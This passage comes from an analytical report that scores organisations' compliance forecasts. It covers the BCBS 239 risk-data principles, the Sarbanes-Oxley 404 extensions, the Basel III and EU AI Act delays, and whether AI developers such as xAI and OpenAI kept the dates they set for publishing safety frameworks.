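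Neither study tested the companies that answered the surveys. App vendors include many tiny businesses, while Capgemini's respondents had revenue above $1 billion. A faulty pop-up is also weak evidence of how a company protects its payroll records. But one failed duty is enough to contradict a claim of full compliance, and any customer could see these failures. To the extent that the surveys and the tests can be compared, the tests give little reason to think that companies underestimated their compliance.

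In 2024, national regulators across Europe reviewed how more than a thousand organizations handled access requests, in an exercise coordinated by the European Data Protection Board. About two-thirds of the regulators rated compliance between average and high. That is better than the app study's result, but the regulators relied heavily on questionnaires, so it is partly another self-assessment. They found that large organizations, and those that receive many requests, tended to comply better than small ones. The smallest companies had also been the least likely in the 2018 Ponemon survey to expect to meet the deadline, so their pessimism seems to have had some basis.

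## Could the largest banks predict when they would comply with Basel's risk-data rules?

The Basel Committee followed the world's largest banks over time, whereas the GDPR surveys didn't follow the same companies. Roughly the same 30 banks said in 2013, and again in 2014, when they would comply with the Committee's principles on risk data. Since the 2016 assessment, their supervisors have rated them against those principles. Supervisors can inspect a bank and order it to produce figures at short notice, so they know far more than a survey firm does. This makes the banks' record the best of the four for scoring forecasts.

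### What full compliance requires

Bankers call the principles BCBS 239, after their number in the Committee's series of publications. Suppose a bank's Frankfurt office has lent to a property company, its New York office has traded derivatives with the company's parent, and its Hong Kong office has bought the company's bonds. If the company runs into trouble, the bank's directors need to know within days how much the bank could lose in total. But the three offices may use different computer systems and list the company under different customer codes, so staff have to match the records by hand.

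The first two of the eleven principles cover governance (who is responsible for the data) and the computer systems that hold it. Under Principles 3 to 6, a bank should gather its risk data accurately, completely and quickly, and be able to answer unexpected questions. Principles 7 to 11 cover the reports that managers and directors receive. The Committee treats the first two as preconditions for the others.

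Banks and supervisors have used the same scale of 1 to 4 for each principle. A 1 means the bank has not implemented the principle. A 2 means it is materially non-compliant and needs to take significant action. A 3 means it is largely compliant and has only minor work left. A 4 means it fully complies using its existing systems. A bank is fully compliant overall only if it has a 4 on all eleven principles.

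### Two forecasts of the same deadline

Banks had three years to prepare for the January 2016 deadline, which the Basel Committee never moved. In the Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013), 10 of 30 banks reported that they would not fully comply in time, mainly because of large computer and data projects that would take several years.

A year later, the banks were more pessimistic about meeting the deadline. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2015), 14 expected to miss it on at least one principle, and 16 planned to comply with all of them. Three banks that had expected to miss the deadline now expected to meet it, so about seven must have switched from expecting to meet it to expecting to miss it. Sixteen banks also lowered at least one of their own ratings. Some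 had run into delays with their computer projects, and several said they now understood better how many risks and subsidiaries the principles covered, as would be expected if banks discover the scope of the work while doing it.

The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2017) reports that only one bank complied by the deadline. The Committee doesn't say which forecast that bank had given, so the hit rate among banks that expected to comply was at most 5 percent for the 2013 forecasts (1 of 20) and 6 percent for the 2014 forecasts (1 of 16). By the same rough measure, the hit rate was 71 percent for US agencies that gave no warning of missing their year 2000 target. At least 13 of the 14 banks that predicted in 2014 that they would miss the Basel deadline were correct, but almost any such forecast would have been, since only one bank complied.

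### Far behind, but on schedule

The Basel Committee was already worried in 2014 that some of the banks' expected compliance dates were "overly ambitious". Fifteen banks rated themselves 2 on Principle 3, which covers data accuracy, but 10 of them still expected to comply with it by the deadline.

The two answers are compatible, since a bank that was far behind could have had a big project due to finish in 2015. But a bank's rating seems to have had little effect on the date it gave. Of the 30 banks, 21 expected to comply with Principle 3 on time. They included 10 of the 15 that needed significant action (67 percent), so they must also have included 11 of the 15 that had rated themselves 3, with only minor work left (73 percent). That is a difference of one bank. The pattern was similar for Principle 2, which covers computer systems. Seventeen banks rated themselves 2 on it and 20 of the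 30 expected to comply in time, so at least 7 of the 17 must have expected to.

Most banks also gave the deadline itself as their date. All 20 that expected to meet the principle on computer systems in time named December 2015 or January 2016. Across the eleven principles, banks gave 262 dates on or before the deadline, and 206 of them (79 percent) fell in those two months. Dates based on the banks' own project plans would probably have varied more. It is more likely that many banks planned backwards from the legal deadline, which leaves no room for delay. Students in the experiments by Buehler and colleagues usually met deadlines that others had set, even when they missed their own earlier predictions, but nearly all the banks missed the legal deadline.

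The banks' ratings of their current state were more believable than their predicted compliance dates. Supervisors discussed the 2014 ratings with the banks and found them "generally credible", though the Committee did not ask supervisors to check them. The banks' average self-rating across the eleven principles was 2.85 in 2014. Supervisors then took over the rating, and their averages were 2.89 for 2016 and 2.91 for 2017, according to figures in the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2018). The banks may have judged themselves correctly in 2014 and then made little progress, or they may have made progress that the ratings didn't show because supervisors applied a stricter standard. In either case, by the supervisors' standard, the banks still had not finished the work they had expected to complete by January 2016.

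Banks were too optimistic even about the principles they thought easy. In 2014, 29 of the 30 expected to comply fully by the deadline with Principle 9, which requires clear and useful reports, and 25 said that only minor work remained. If all 29 had succeeded, the average rating for that principle would have been at least 3.9. Supervisors' ratings for 2016 averaged 3.1, the same as the banks' own ratings in 2014.

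Some of the banks' self-ratings were also questionable. Seven banks called their risk reports fully comprehensive while admitting that the data behind them were not fully complete. The Basel Committee suspected that banks were overrating their reports, since staff still assembled many of them by hand, especially in a crisis.

### New dates after the miss

Two weeks before the deadline, the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2015) acknowledged that "important challenges remain" and called for independent evaluations of the banks early in 2016. Supervisors then began to fill in the Committee's surveys, so the later compliance dates are the supervisors' expectations for each bank. The banks' own plans probably influenced these dates, because the Committee asked every bank to give its supervisor a roadmap to full compliance by June 2017.

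After the missed deadline, supervisors expected most banks to need about two more years. According to Investment Executive's summary of the 2017 report, one bank was compliant, one was expected to be shortly, 24 were expected to be by the end of 2018, and four were expected to take longer. Supervisors had expected 11 banks to be compliant by the end of 2017, but the Basel Committee reported that only three were. The number expected to finish after 2018 rose from four to 13, with some not due until 2021, according to the software company Gresham. The other 17 were either compliant or due to be by the end of 2018.

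The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) found that none of 34 banks was fully compliant at the end of 2018. Three had earned the top rating on every principle a year earlier but had since lost it. The report also gave new expected compliance dates: ten banks by 2019, 13 more by 2020, six by 2021 and five later. The Committee's 2023 report of the same title found that two of 31 banks were fully compliant in June 2022.

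| Forecast made | For | Expected to comply | Did comply | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, by banks | January 2016 | 20 of 30 | 1 | 5% |
| 2014, by banks | January 2016 | 16 of 30 | 1 | 6% |
| 2016, by supervisors | End of 2017 | 11 of 30 | 3 | 27% |
| 2016, by supervisors | End of 2018 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 34 | 0% |
| End of 2017, by supervisors | End of 2018 | 17 of 30 | 0 of 34 | 0% |
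| 2019, by supervisors | End of 2021 | 29 of 34 | 2 of 31 (June 2022) | About 8% |

The list of G-SIBs changes, so the group of banks differs slightly from one assessment to the next, but this hardly affects the scores. Even if the three banks missing from the 2022 group had all expected to comply by the end of 2021, at least 26 of the remaining 31 had predicted they would be compliant by then, and two were. So few banks complied that even the highest possible hit rate is low, whereas the GDPR surveys left a wide range of possible rates.

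Forecasters also repeated their mistake with each new date. The typical bank was due to finish in January 2016, then in 2018, then in 2020, and after the first miss each new date was no more than about two years away. Once a three-year plan had failed almost everywhere, forecasters could reasonably have considered how long the banks had already taken and how much their ratings had improved. At the end of 2017, the average rating was only 0.1 above the banks' self-rating for 2013. A bank that planned in January 2013 to comply in three years, and still had not by June 2022, had a slip ratio of at least 3.1.

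The pandemic may not fully explain why banks missed the compliance dates that supervisors forecast in 2019. It strained banks' systems, and some had to go back to compiling reports by hand. But ten banks were due to comply by the end of 2019, before the pandemic could have delayed them. The Committee published no assessment between the end of 2018 and June 2022, so some of the ten may have complied briefly and then lost the rating, as the three earlier banks did.

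The accuracy of the 2019 forecasts depends on whether they are judged against full or near-full compliance. The Basel Committee listed expected dates of "full compliance" in a table, but wrote beside it that most banks expected to implement the principles "fully or in large part" by the end of 2020. By June 2022 most banks had a 3 or a 4 on most principles, so the forecast was reasonably good by the looser standard but failed almost completely by the stricter one. The table is probably the better guide to what supervisors meant, since the Committee had asked about full compliance in every earlier round.

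Supervisors had access to the banks and little to gain from an early date, yet their forecasts were about as poor. This also weakens the idea that the banks' dates were wrong only because the banks wanted to look good. In the year 2000 case, the outsiders had been too pessimistic. One reason for the difference may be that GAO's auditors and Horn's staff calculated from the pace of past work, while the bank supervisors were probably working from the banks' own plans.

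### Why the dates kept slipping

The Basel Committee most often names old computer systems as the cause. Many large banks grew by buying other banks and kept the systems they acquired. Replacing these systems involves projects that depend on one another, so a delay in one can hold up the rest. A bank may be unable to build a single customer database until its subsidiaries adopt the same codes, and a foreign subsidiary may need a major upgrade to change its system because it also has to follow local rules. In its 2023 report, the Committee said that several banks had not fully assessed this complexity and had set ambitious timelines.

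The projects were also short of money. In 2014, the banks that commented on funding told the Committee that their data projects were fully funded through normal budgets. Nearly a decade later, the Committee concluded that compliance programmes were often underfunded, too narrow and short of attention from boards and senior managers. The later judgment is probably more accurate because it draws on supervisors' inspections and on how the projects turned out. A project can also receive its full budget and still be underfunded if the bank approved too little.

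Some boards may not have known how far behind their banks were. The Basel Committee reported in 2018 that senior managers at some banks lacked enough information about the limits of the data, such as gaps left by projects that covered too few parts of the business. Managers who don't know about such gaps can approve an optimistic compliance date in good faith.

The banks that expected to miss the deadline didn't seem very worried. In 2014, nine or ten expected to be late with their computer systems, but none thought the delay would materially harm its decisions about risk. They planned to rely on manual work and expert judgment in the meantime. Managers who expect no material harm from a delay will find it easy to put other projects first.

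Penalties were mild too. The Committee found that supervisors mostly sent follow-up letters or ordered independent reviews. They very rarely used the most costly measures available to them, which were raising a bank's capital requirement and restricting its business. Some countries never made the principles binding. The closest thing to a public penalty came in 2018, when the US Federal Reserve rejected Deutsche Bank's capital plan, citing weaknesses in its data capabilities and controls among other reasons. A former regulator told the trade publication Risk.net, in *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239*, that these weaknesses were central to the principles, but the Federal Reserve would not say whether the principles had played a part.

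No single explanation fits the whole record. Scope discovery explains the changes between 2013 and 2014 well, because banks were still learning what the rules covered. It explains less by 2019, because a bank that has had six years of surprises should expect more. Forecasters who still allowed only a year or two were committing the planning fallacy that Kahneman and Tversky described. There is less evidence that banks misstated their forecasts strategically. Almost half the banks told their supervisors in 2014 that they would be late, which suggests that admitting it did not hurt them much. But a bank could still have gained by promising full compliance a year or two ahead, since the promise delayed scrutiny and breaking it carried little risk.

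### How strict was the test?

The banks' strongest defence is that counting only full compliance hides real progress. A bank that had put people in charge of its data, agreed on common definitions and automated half its reports would still have counted as a miss in every row of the table above. Every principle's average rating rose between the 2017 and 2019 assessments. In 2014, 17 of 30 banks rated themselves materially non-compliant on computer systems, and in the 2019 assessment supervisors gave only nine of the banks that rating. Ratings for 2022 were also generally better than for 2017.

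Requiring a 4 on every principle also sets a severe standard. If a bank had a 90 percent chance of a 4 on each of the eleven principles, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 31 percent chance of getting all eleven. The real chance would be higher, because the principles depend on one another and a bank with good systems tends to do well on most of them. Some banks that missed were certainly much closer than others, but the hit rate counts them all as misses.

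This defence has limits because progress since 2019 has been mixed. By June 2022 the average rating had fallen for governance, timely data and accurate reports, and one bank had dropped to a 1 on governance. At the pace of improvement before 2019, the average rating would have taken more than 40 years to reach 4. Similar straight-line projections greatly underestimated readiness for the year 2000, and the Basel Committee warned that banks' computer projects take years and may not improve a rating until supervisors have checked the results. Ratings did then rise, though far less than the share of compliant government systems had.

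Supervisors also became stricter. The Committee listed rising expectations and underestimated work among the reasons that dates slipped. Some supervisors decided that the original scope was too small and told banks to apply the principles to more of their business. They also began to visit more often, and some reported that their findings on site could be "surprisingly different" from what banks had told them remotely. Others ran fire drills, in which a bank has to produce an unfamiliar report quickly. *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239* reports that supervisors downgraded two banks from compliant to materially non-compliant on two principles between assessments. A stricter assessment is a more likely explanation than both banks' systems getting worse in a year.

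If a stricter inspection finds that a bank's staff correct figures by hand without proper controls, the bank was never compliant and its earlier rating was wrong. If the supervisor instead asks for something that nobody required in 2013, the bank can fairly object that its forecast was about a different test. Holger Harreis of the consultancy McKinsey told Risk.net that supervisors raise their expectations as they see better practices elsewhere. The published ratings don't show how much of the slippage came from stricter inspections and how much from higher standards. But higher standards can't explain why only one bank complied by the original deadline, unless supervisors had already raised them well above what the banks had expected in 2014.

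Stacy Coleman, who represented the Federal Reserve in the group that drafted the principles, recalled questioning the three-year deadline and thinking that five years was more realistic. A five-year deadline would have fallen in January 2018, when three of 30 banks were compliant. Coleman's estimate was closer than the official one but still far too short for most banks.

Vague rules made compliance harder to predict. The Committee deliberately set no numerical benchmarks because banks differ so much in size and business. Banks struggled, for example, to work out what threshold their supervisors would accept for leaving out minor data. One executive at a Swiss bank told Risk.net that supervisors themselves did not "have a clue". The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, found in 2018 that no bank in its review was fully compliant. Mondaq's *BCBS 239*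 (2018) describes the review's findings as strikingly similar to the Committee's. This similarity makes it less likely that the low ratings reflected one group's unusual reading of the rules.

Some banks would score their own forecasts much higher. In the 2022 assessment, banks tended to judge their compliance more favourably than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant, in some cases since several assessments earlier, despite serious data-quality problems and repair programmes that would take years. Most of these banks read the principles narrowly enough to exclude the broader data problems. On that reading, a bank could have met its January 2016 date and still be unable to produce reliable figures on time. The narrow reading may be honest, since the principles were written to leave room for judgment, but it also redefines compliance. An outsider told only that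 a bank was "fully compliant" could not tell which reading it had used.

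## What happens when the deadline itself moves?

The Basel Committee did not move its risk-data deadline, so nearly every large bank missed it in public. Other rule-makers have often granted more time. A rule-maker that grants an extension is partly admitting that its own forecast was wrong, either about how fast firms could work or about how fast officials could write the guidance firms needed. Nobody then finds out how many firms would have been ready on the original date.

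### Six extensions and an exemption

The SEC originally gave smaller public companies, those with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, ten months longer than larger ones to comply with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These smaller companies made up about 44 percent of US companies that filed regular reports. The SEC's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2006) describes the first four extensions, and the SEC's 2008 release of the same title and its 2009 release contain the last two. Each date in the table applies to fiscal years ending on or after that day.

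| Decision | Management's assessment | Auditor's opinion | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 15 April 2005 | 15 April 2005 | Original dates |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 | 15 July 2005 | Auditors needed time to apply their new standard |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 | 15 July 2006 | Guidance for small companies was on its way |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 | 15 July 2007 | The same guidance was still unfinished |
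| December 2006 | 15 December 2007 | 15 December 2008 | The SEC was writing its own guidance, and a new auditing standard was coming |
| June 2008 | No change | 15 December 2009 | The SEC was studying costs, and auditors were awaiting final guidance on small companies |
| October 2009 | No change | 15 June 2010 | The study had only just come out, and many companies might not have prepared |
| July 2010 | No change | Never | Congress exempted them |

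The SEC originally gave small companies 22 months from the rule's adoption to the end of the first fiscal year it covered. Extensions lengthened this to 84 months for the auditor's opinion. If the original date counts as the SEC's forecast of when small companies could comply, its slip ratio was at least 3.8 (84/22). This is a minimum because Congress removed the requirement before it took effect.

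Much of the delay came from work the authorities had not finished. In June 2008 the SEC extended the deadline partly to study whether its lighter rules had cut costs, and it hoped to release the first findings that autumn. It published the study on 2 October 2009, about a year late and ten weeks before the new deadline. Eleven days later it gave companies another six months, partly because it feared many "may not have prepared" while they waited for the study.

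Of the 36 people and organizations that wrote to the SEC about the 2006 extension, 35 generally supported it. The exception, the Council of Institutional Investors, cited anecdotal evidence that small companies had not used the earlier extensions to prepare. The SEC replied that this extension was different because managers would have to publish their own assessment a year before the auditor's first opinion. The 67 letters about a further extension in 2008 split about evenly, and many opponents argued that companies had already had enough time. But 49 of those letters came from students at one university in Wisconsin, so the split is weak evidence of what companies or investors thought.

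When the SEC announced the sixth extension, its chair, Mary Schapiro, promised that "there will be no further Commission extensions". Cooley's *SEC extends SOX 404(b) compliance date—again—for non-accelerated filers* said this sounded familiar and pointed to a bill introduced that month to exempt certain small businesses. Schapiro kept the promise, but Congress exempted the smaller companies in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. According to the SEC's 2010 release on the exemption, about 4,700 companies no longer had to include an auditor's opinion, though they still had to publish management's assessment.

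The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) extended the exemption to many somewhat larger companies with annual revenue below $100 million. In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising one of its size thresholds from $700 million to $2 billion, which the accounting firm Schneider Downs expects would exempt significantly more companies.

### Basel III and the wait for other countries

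Basel III is a set of international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Capital is money from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee finalized most of the last part of Basel III in December 2017. That part includes new market-risk rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which cover losses on a bank's trading. The Committee cannot make law, so each member has to write the standards into its own rules.

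A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Defers Basel III Implementation* (2020) gives the original start date for the final Basel III standards as 1 January 2022. In March 2020 the Basel Committee (2020) moved it to 1 January 2023 to free staff at banks and supervisors to deal with the pandemic. Most members missed the new date. By the end of September 2025, according to the Basel Committee, the new credit and operational risk rules were in effect in around 80 percent of its 27 member jurisdictions, and the market-risk rules in nearly 40 percent. More than 40 percent of members had brought final standards into effect only in the previous 12 months.

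Measured progress also depends on what counts as implementing the standards. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*, in Risk.net, reported that only about a third of jurisdictions had fully implemented every revised standard by the same September. In March 2026 the Committee's oversight body said that about 75 percent had implemented the standards or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026). The higher figure is a self-assessment that includes jurisdictions still expecting to implement the standards, much as some GDPR surveys counted companies that hoped to catch up.

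| Jurisdiction | Most of the final package | Market-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In effect since 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2027, postponed from 2025 and then from 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 1 January 2027, postponed from 2026 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for banks' own risk models |
| United States | No start date in the March 2026 proposal | No start date in the March 2026 proposal |

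The December 2017 agreement allowed about four years for implementation. The European Union began applying most of the package just over seven years after the agreement, a slip ratio (actual time divided by planned time) of 1.7. The British ratio will be 2.2 if the 2027 start date holds.

European officials have mainly blamed delays elsewhere for their postponements of the market-risk rules. The European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025) announced the second postponement, which Regulation Tomorrow's report of the decision (2025) attributed to further delays by some major jurisdictions. Britain gave a similar reason. Regulation Tomorrow's *Draft SI The Capital Requirements Regulation Market Risk Transitional Provision Regulations 2026* (2026) says the government saw a risk of extra burdens and complexity for UK firms if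 it moved first on the rules for banks' own models. The Bank of England has also said it allowed extra time to take account of how other countries implement the rules.

The United States was delaying the others for domestic reasons. US regulators first proposed their version of the Basel III rules in July 2023, and it met "significant backlash", according to the law firm Debevoise (2026). They published a second full proposal in March 2026 (Simpson Thacher, *Basel III Endgame Evolution*, 2026), and by 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its rules (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*). Each country that waits for the slowest large member gives the others another reason to wait.

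By June 2026 the Commission had used up its legal power to postpone the EU's market-risk rules. It kept the 2027 start date but adopted adjustments that will ease the rules for three years. An EU document explaining the plan describes an overall multiplier meant to offset differences from other countries' rules. Easing the rules while keeping the date is close to redefinition, except that the Commission announced the change openly.

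### The AI Act's late change

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as its general application date. The strictest obligations were due to begin that day for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. Companies were expecting detailed technical standards they could follow to show that they met the act's general requirements, but the standards were not ready.

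In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that would have let the obligations begin once standards and other support were available. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, they would have begun no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The law firm saw the change as an acknowledgment that compliance has to be technically and institutionally feasible.

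The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, turned the backstops into fixed start dates, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they commit legislators to a new forecast of when companies will have what they need. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either extend the deadline again or enforce the rules without the standards.

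The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described publication as coming "at the very last minute". The preparation period for stand-alone systems grew from 24 months to 40, a slip ratio of about 1.7. Other parts of the act kept their dates, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* stresses that 2 August 2026 remained the general application date.

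### How much the stated reasons reveal

Outsiders can learn different things about readiness from each official reason for a delay. If a regulator postpones a rule because guidance is late, anyone can check whether the guidance exists. The delay shows that the authorities misjudged their timetable, but little about the readiness of firms, some of which may have been able to comply anyway. Firms also have good reason to put off expensive work while the details could still change.

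A claim that industry isn't ready is harder to check, because officials usually depend on what firms tell them, and some of those firms want more time. The SEC's concern in 2009 was plausible, but its release gave no count of unprepared companies. The investors who opposed a delay had their own interest in receiving audited reports sooner.

A delay made because of competition between countries is the weakest evidence about readiness. A bank could have finished its new trading systems and still want its government to delay, because it may lose business if the rule applies only at home. WatersTechnology's *Basel III Progress Report* does describe an earlier Basel Committee review that found banks in some jurisdictions were having trouble adapting their computer systems. But we can't infer from the delays to the market-risk rules how many banks would have missed the original date.

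Officials can have several reasons for moving a deadline and publish the least embarrassing one. They might blame late guidance to avoid calling firms negligent, or foreign governments to avoid admitting that domestic banks lobbied for relief.

### Does expecting an extension delay the work?

Waiting can be a sensible business decision. Suppose a company can prepare early for $300,000 or wait for the regulator's final decision and rush the work for $450,000. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that lawmakers will exempt it, waiting costs $270,000 on average. With these figures, waiting is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exemption is above one in three. After five extensions, a small company in 2009 could reasonably have thought its chances were better than that, and one that waited until July 2010 avoided the cost of the audit.

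An extension without an exemption gives a company less reason to wait, because the company still has to do the work. Even then, waiting benefited some small companies, since regulators replaced the first auditing standard with a lighter one in 2007. The SEC warned that planning under compressed timeframes would raise costs, so the example assumes that a rushed job costs more.

The evidence that companies do this is thin. The Council of Institutional Investors cited only anecdotes, and the SEC raised a concern but did not measure the problem. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, for Risk.net, that without a deadline, banks' risk teams will struggle to get the resources to begin. This is a slightly different problem, because it affects even managers who want to start.

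The SEC's first extension for larger companies could provide a test of whether companies use extra time to prepare, because it gave more time to those with a June year-end but not to those with a December one. If they do, the June group should have reported fewer weaknesses in its first audited year than the December group. The comparison would need care because the June group also had the advantage of watching others go first.

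Fixed deadlines don't guarantee early work either, as the banks' risk-data record shows. But a company counting on an extension may know exactly how long the work takes and have decided not to start. That is a different mistake from the planning fallacy, or no mistake at all. If the company tells a survey that it will be ready by the deadline, it may mean whatever deadline finally applies.

### Scoring a forecast after the date has gone

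Suppose 150 firms say they will comply by January, and 75 of them are on course to do so. In the autumn the regulator extends the deadline by a year, and 135 of the 150 comply by the new date. The published hit rate is 90 percent because it counts the 60 firms that needed the extra time as successes. Under the old deadline it would have been 50 percent.

Inspecting the firms in January would not show how many would have been ready without the extension. Some of the 75 would have slowed down after hearing about it, so an inspector might find only 40 ready, or 27 percent. It is best to compare each firm's progress with its own plan just before the regulator announces the change, but even that is too late if firms already expect an extension. Companies could see the proposal to extend the AI Act deadline eight months before it became law, so a survey from early 2026 about readiness for that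 August is almost impossible to score.

The slip ratio preserves more information, because an extension doesn't change how long a firm originally planned to take. It still doesn't distinguish misjudgment from deliberate delay, so scorers should at least report separately how many forecasts were tied to a date that later moved.

Exemptions distort the record further because auditors gave opinions on larger companies' controls in their first year under Sarbanes-Oxley but not on those of the smaller, exempt companies. Corporate Compliance Insights' *The ABCs of Sarbanes-Oxley 404* quotes a study by SEC staff in which about 28 percent of smaller companies reported ineffective controls, against 4.5 percent of larger ones. Small companies have fewer people to divide tasks among, so the difference doesn't show that the extensions made them complacent. It does suggest that a record limited to larger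 companies makes corporate readiness look better than it was. The 28 percent is probably too low, since it comes from managers' own assessments and the study included no auditor's opinion on those companies' controls.

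## Have AI developers kept the dates they set for safety measures?

Most of AI developers' safety deadlines are voluntary promises, and nobody fines them for being late, so they rarely need a postponement like the SEC gave small companies for Sarbanes-Oxley. The table lists dated promises by developers other than Anthropic, which has set and graded so many goals that its record needs separate treatment. For comparison, the table also includes one goal for AI capabilities, OpenAI's "research intern".

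| Developer | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 companies at the Seoul summit | Publish a frontier safety framework | 10 February 2025 | Nine on time, one draft, six without one in December 2025 |
| xAI | Replace its draft framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Give a safety team 20% of its computing power | Over four years from July 2023 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
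| OpenAI | Have a board committee review its safety processes | 90 days from 28 May 2024 | Review completed, results published 16 September 2024 |
| OpenAI | Let creators keep their work out of AI training | "By 2025" | Not in place when 2025 began |
| OpenAI | Add parental controls to ChatGPT | Within a month of 2 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Build an automated research intern | September 2026 | Announced in early September 2026 |
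| Six companies in a White House accord | Hire an external safety auditor | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |

This list probably leaves out more kept promises than broken ones, because the news usually covers a safety date only when a developer misses it.

### The Seoul deadline

At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine of them (56 percent) had published one by then. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its own four days before the Seoul promise became public. Of the other 13 companies, which still had to write one, six (46 percent) finished on time.

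Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its safety policy in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 published theirs in the week or so ending on the day the Paris summit opened. The largest banks, which had to build new data systems, had also planned to finish at the last moment, and nearly all failed, but writing a policy document is a far smaller job.

Most companies that missed the date didn't publish later either. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, listed twelve published frameworks in December 2025, including those from Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments after Seoul. The index had listed the same twelve developers in March 2025, so no new company had published in the nine months after the summit. Among the original signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in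 Abu Dhabi had published nothing that METR counted. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Companies had just under nine months to keep the promise, and more than 18 had passed by December 2025. The slip ratio for those that had not published was at least 2.1, and some may never publish. IBM and Samsung may believe that what they released was enough. Inflection lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit, so it may have had no frontier model to write about. The Paris summit was also the only deadline in the promise, so a company that missed it had no later date to meet.

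### What the frameworks contain

In Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks setting out the thresholds at which they considered a risk intolerable, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

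METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, contain all three of these, and they also contain the other six elements. Amazon's and xAI's lack conditions for halting development, Magic's lacks conditions for halting deployment, and Cohere's has none of the three. On this stricter test, six of the 16 original signatories (38 percent) had done what they promised. The figure for February 2025 may have been lower, because METR assessed the versions current in December and some companies had revised theirs since the summit.

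Companies also made their commitments conditional. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Critics asked at the time whether publishing a document with such conditions kept the Seoul promise.

Developers can reply that firm rules would have been premature. Microsoft, for example, defends the qualitative thresholds in its framework as a way to stay flexible while people are still learning how to assess these risks. This is a reasonable defense of vague thresholds, but it is less convincing for the missing conditions on halting, since a company can say it will stop without knowing exactly what would make it stop.

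### xAI's two deadlines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published only a draft on the day the Paris summit opened. The draft said that it applied to future models not yet in development, and that a revised version would follow within three months. That made the new deadline 10 May 2025, which xAI missed. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' promises, drew attention to the miss. In July xAI released a major new model, Grok 4, still without a final framework, and it published the framework on 20 August.

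The final version of xAI's framework was 102 days late. The slip ratio is 2.1 measured from the draft and 1.7 measured from the Seoul promise. Both are well above what the document's length would suggest, and xAI already had a draft to work from. xAI had also chosen the missed date itself, after the summit had shown how much work a framework needed.

xAI did better with its next deadline. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the version of xAI's framework that cites the law carries the date 30 December 2025. The obvious explanation is that xAI took a legal date more seriously than a voluntary one. But revising a framework is easier than writing the first one, and a single company can't show how others respond to the law. The GDPR also had a legal deadline, with much larger fines, and most German companies still had not fully complied four months after it. Legal dates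 probably work best for duties that a company can discharge by publishing something.

### What California's law has changed

Under Senate Bill 53, the largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the companies may choose their own rules but must then keep them. Companies can be fined for ignoring these previously voluntary frameworks, and the law soon led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had ignored its own.

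Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In it, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control (a model escaping human oversight). OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026.

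OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the newer document explains how its practices line up with particular regulations.

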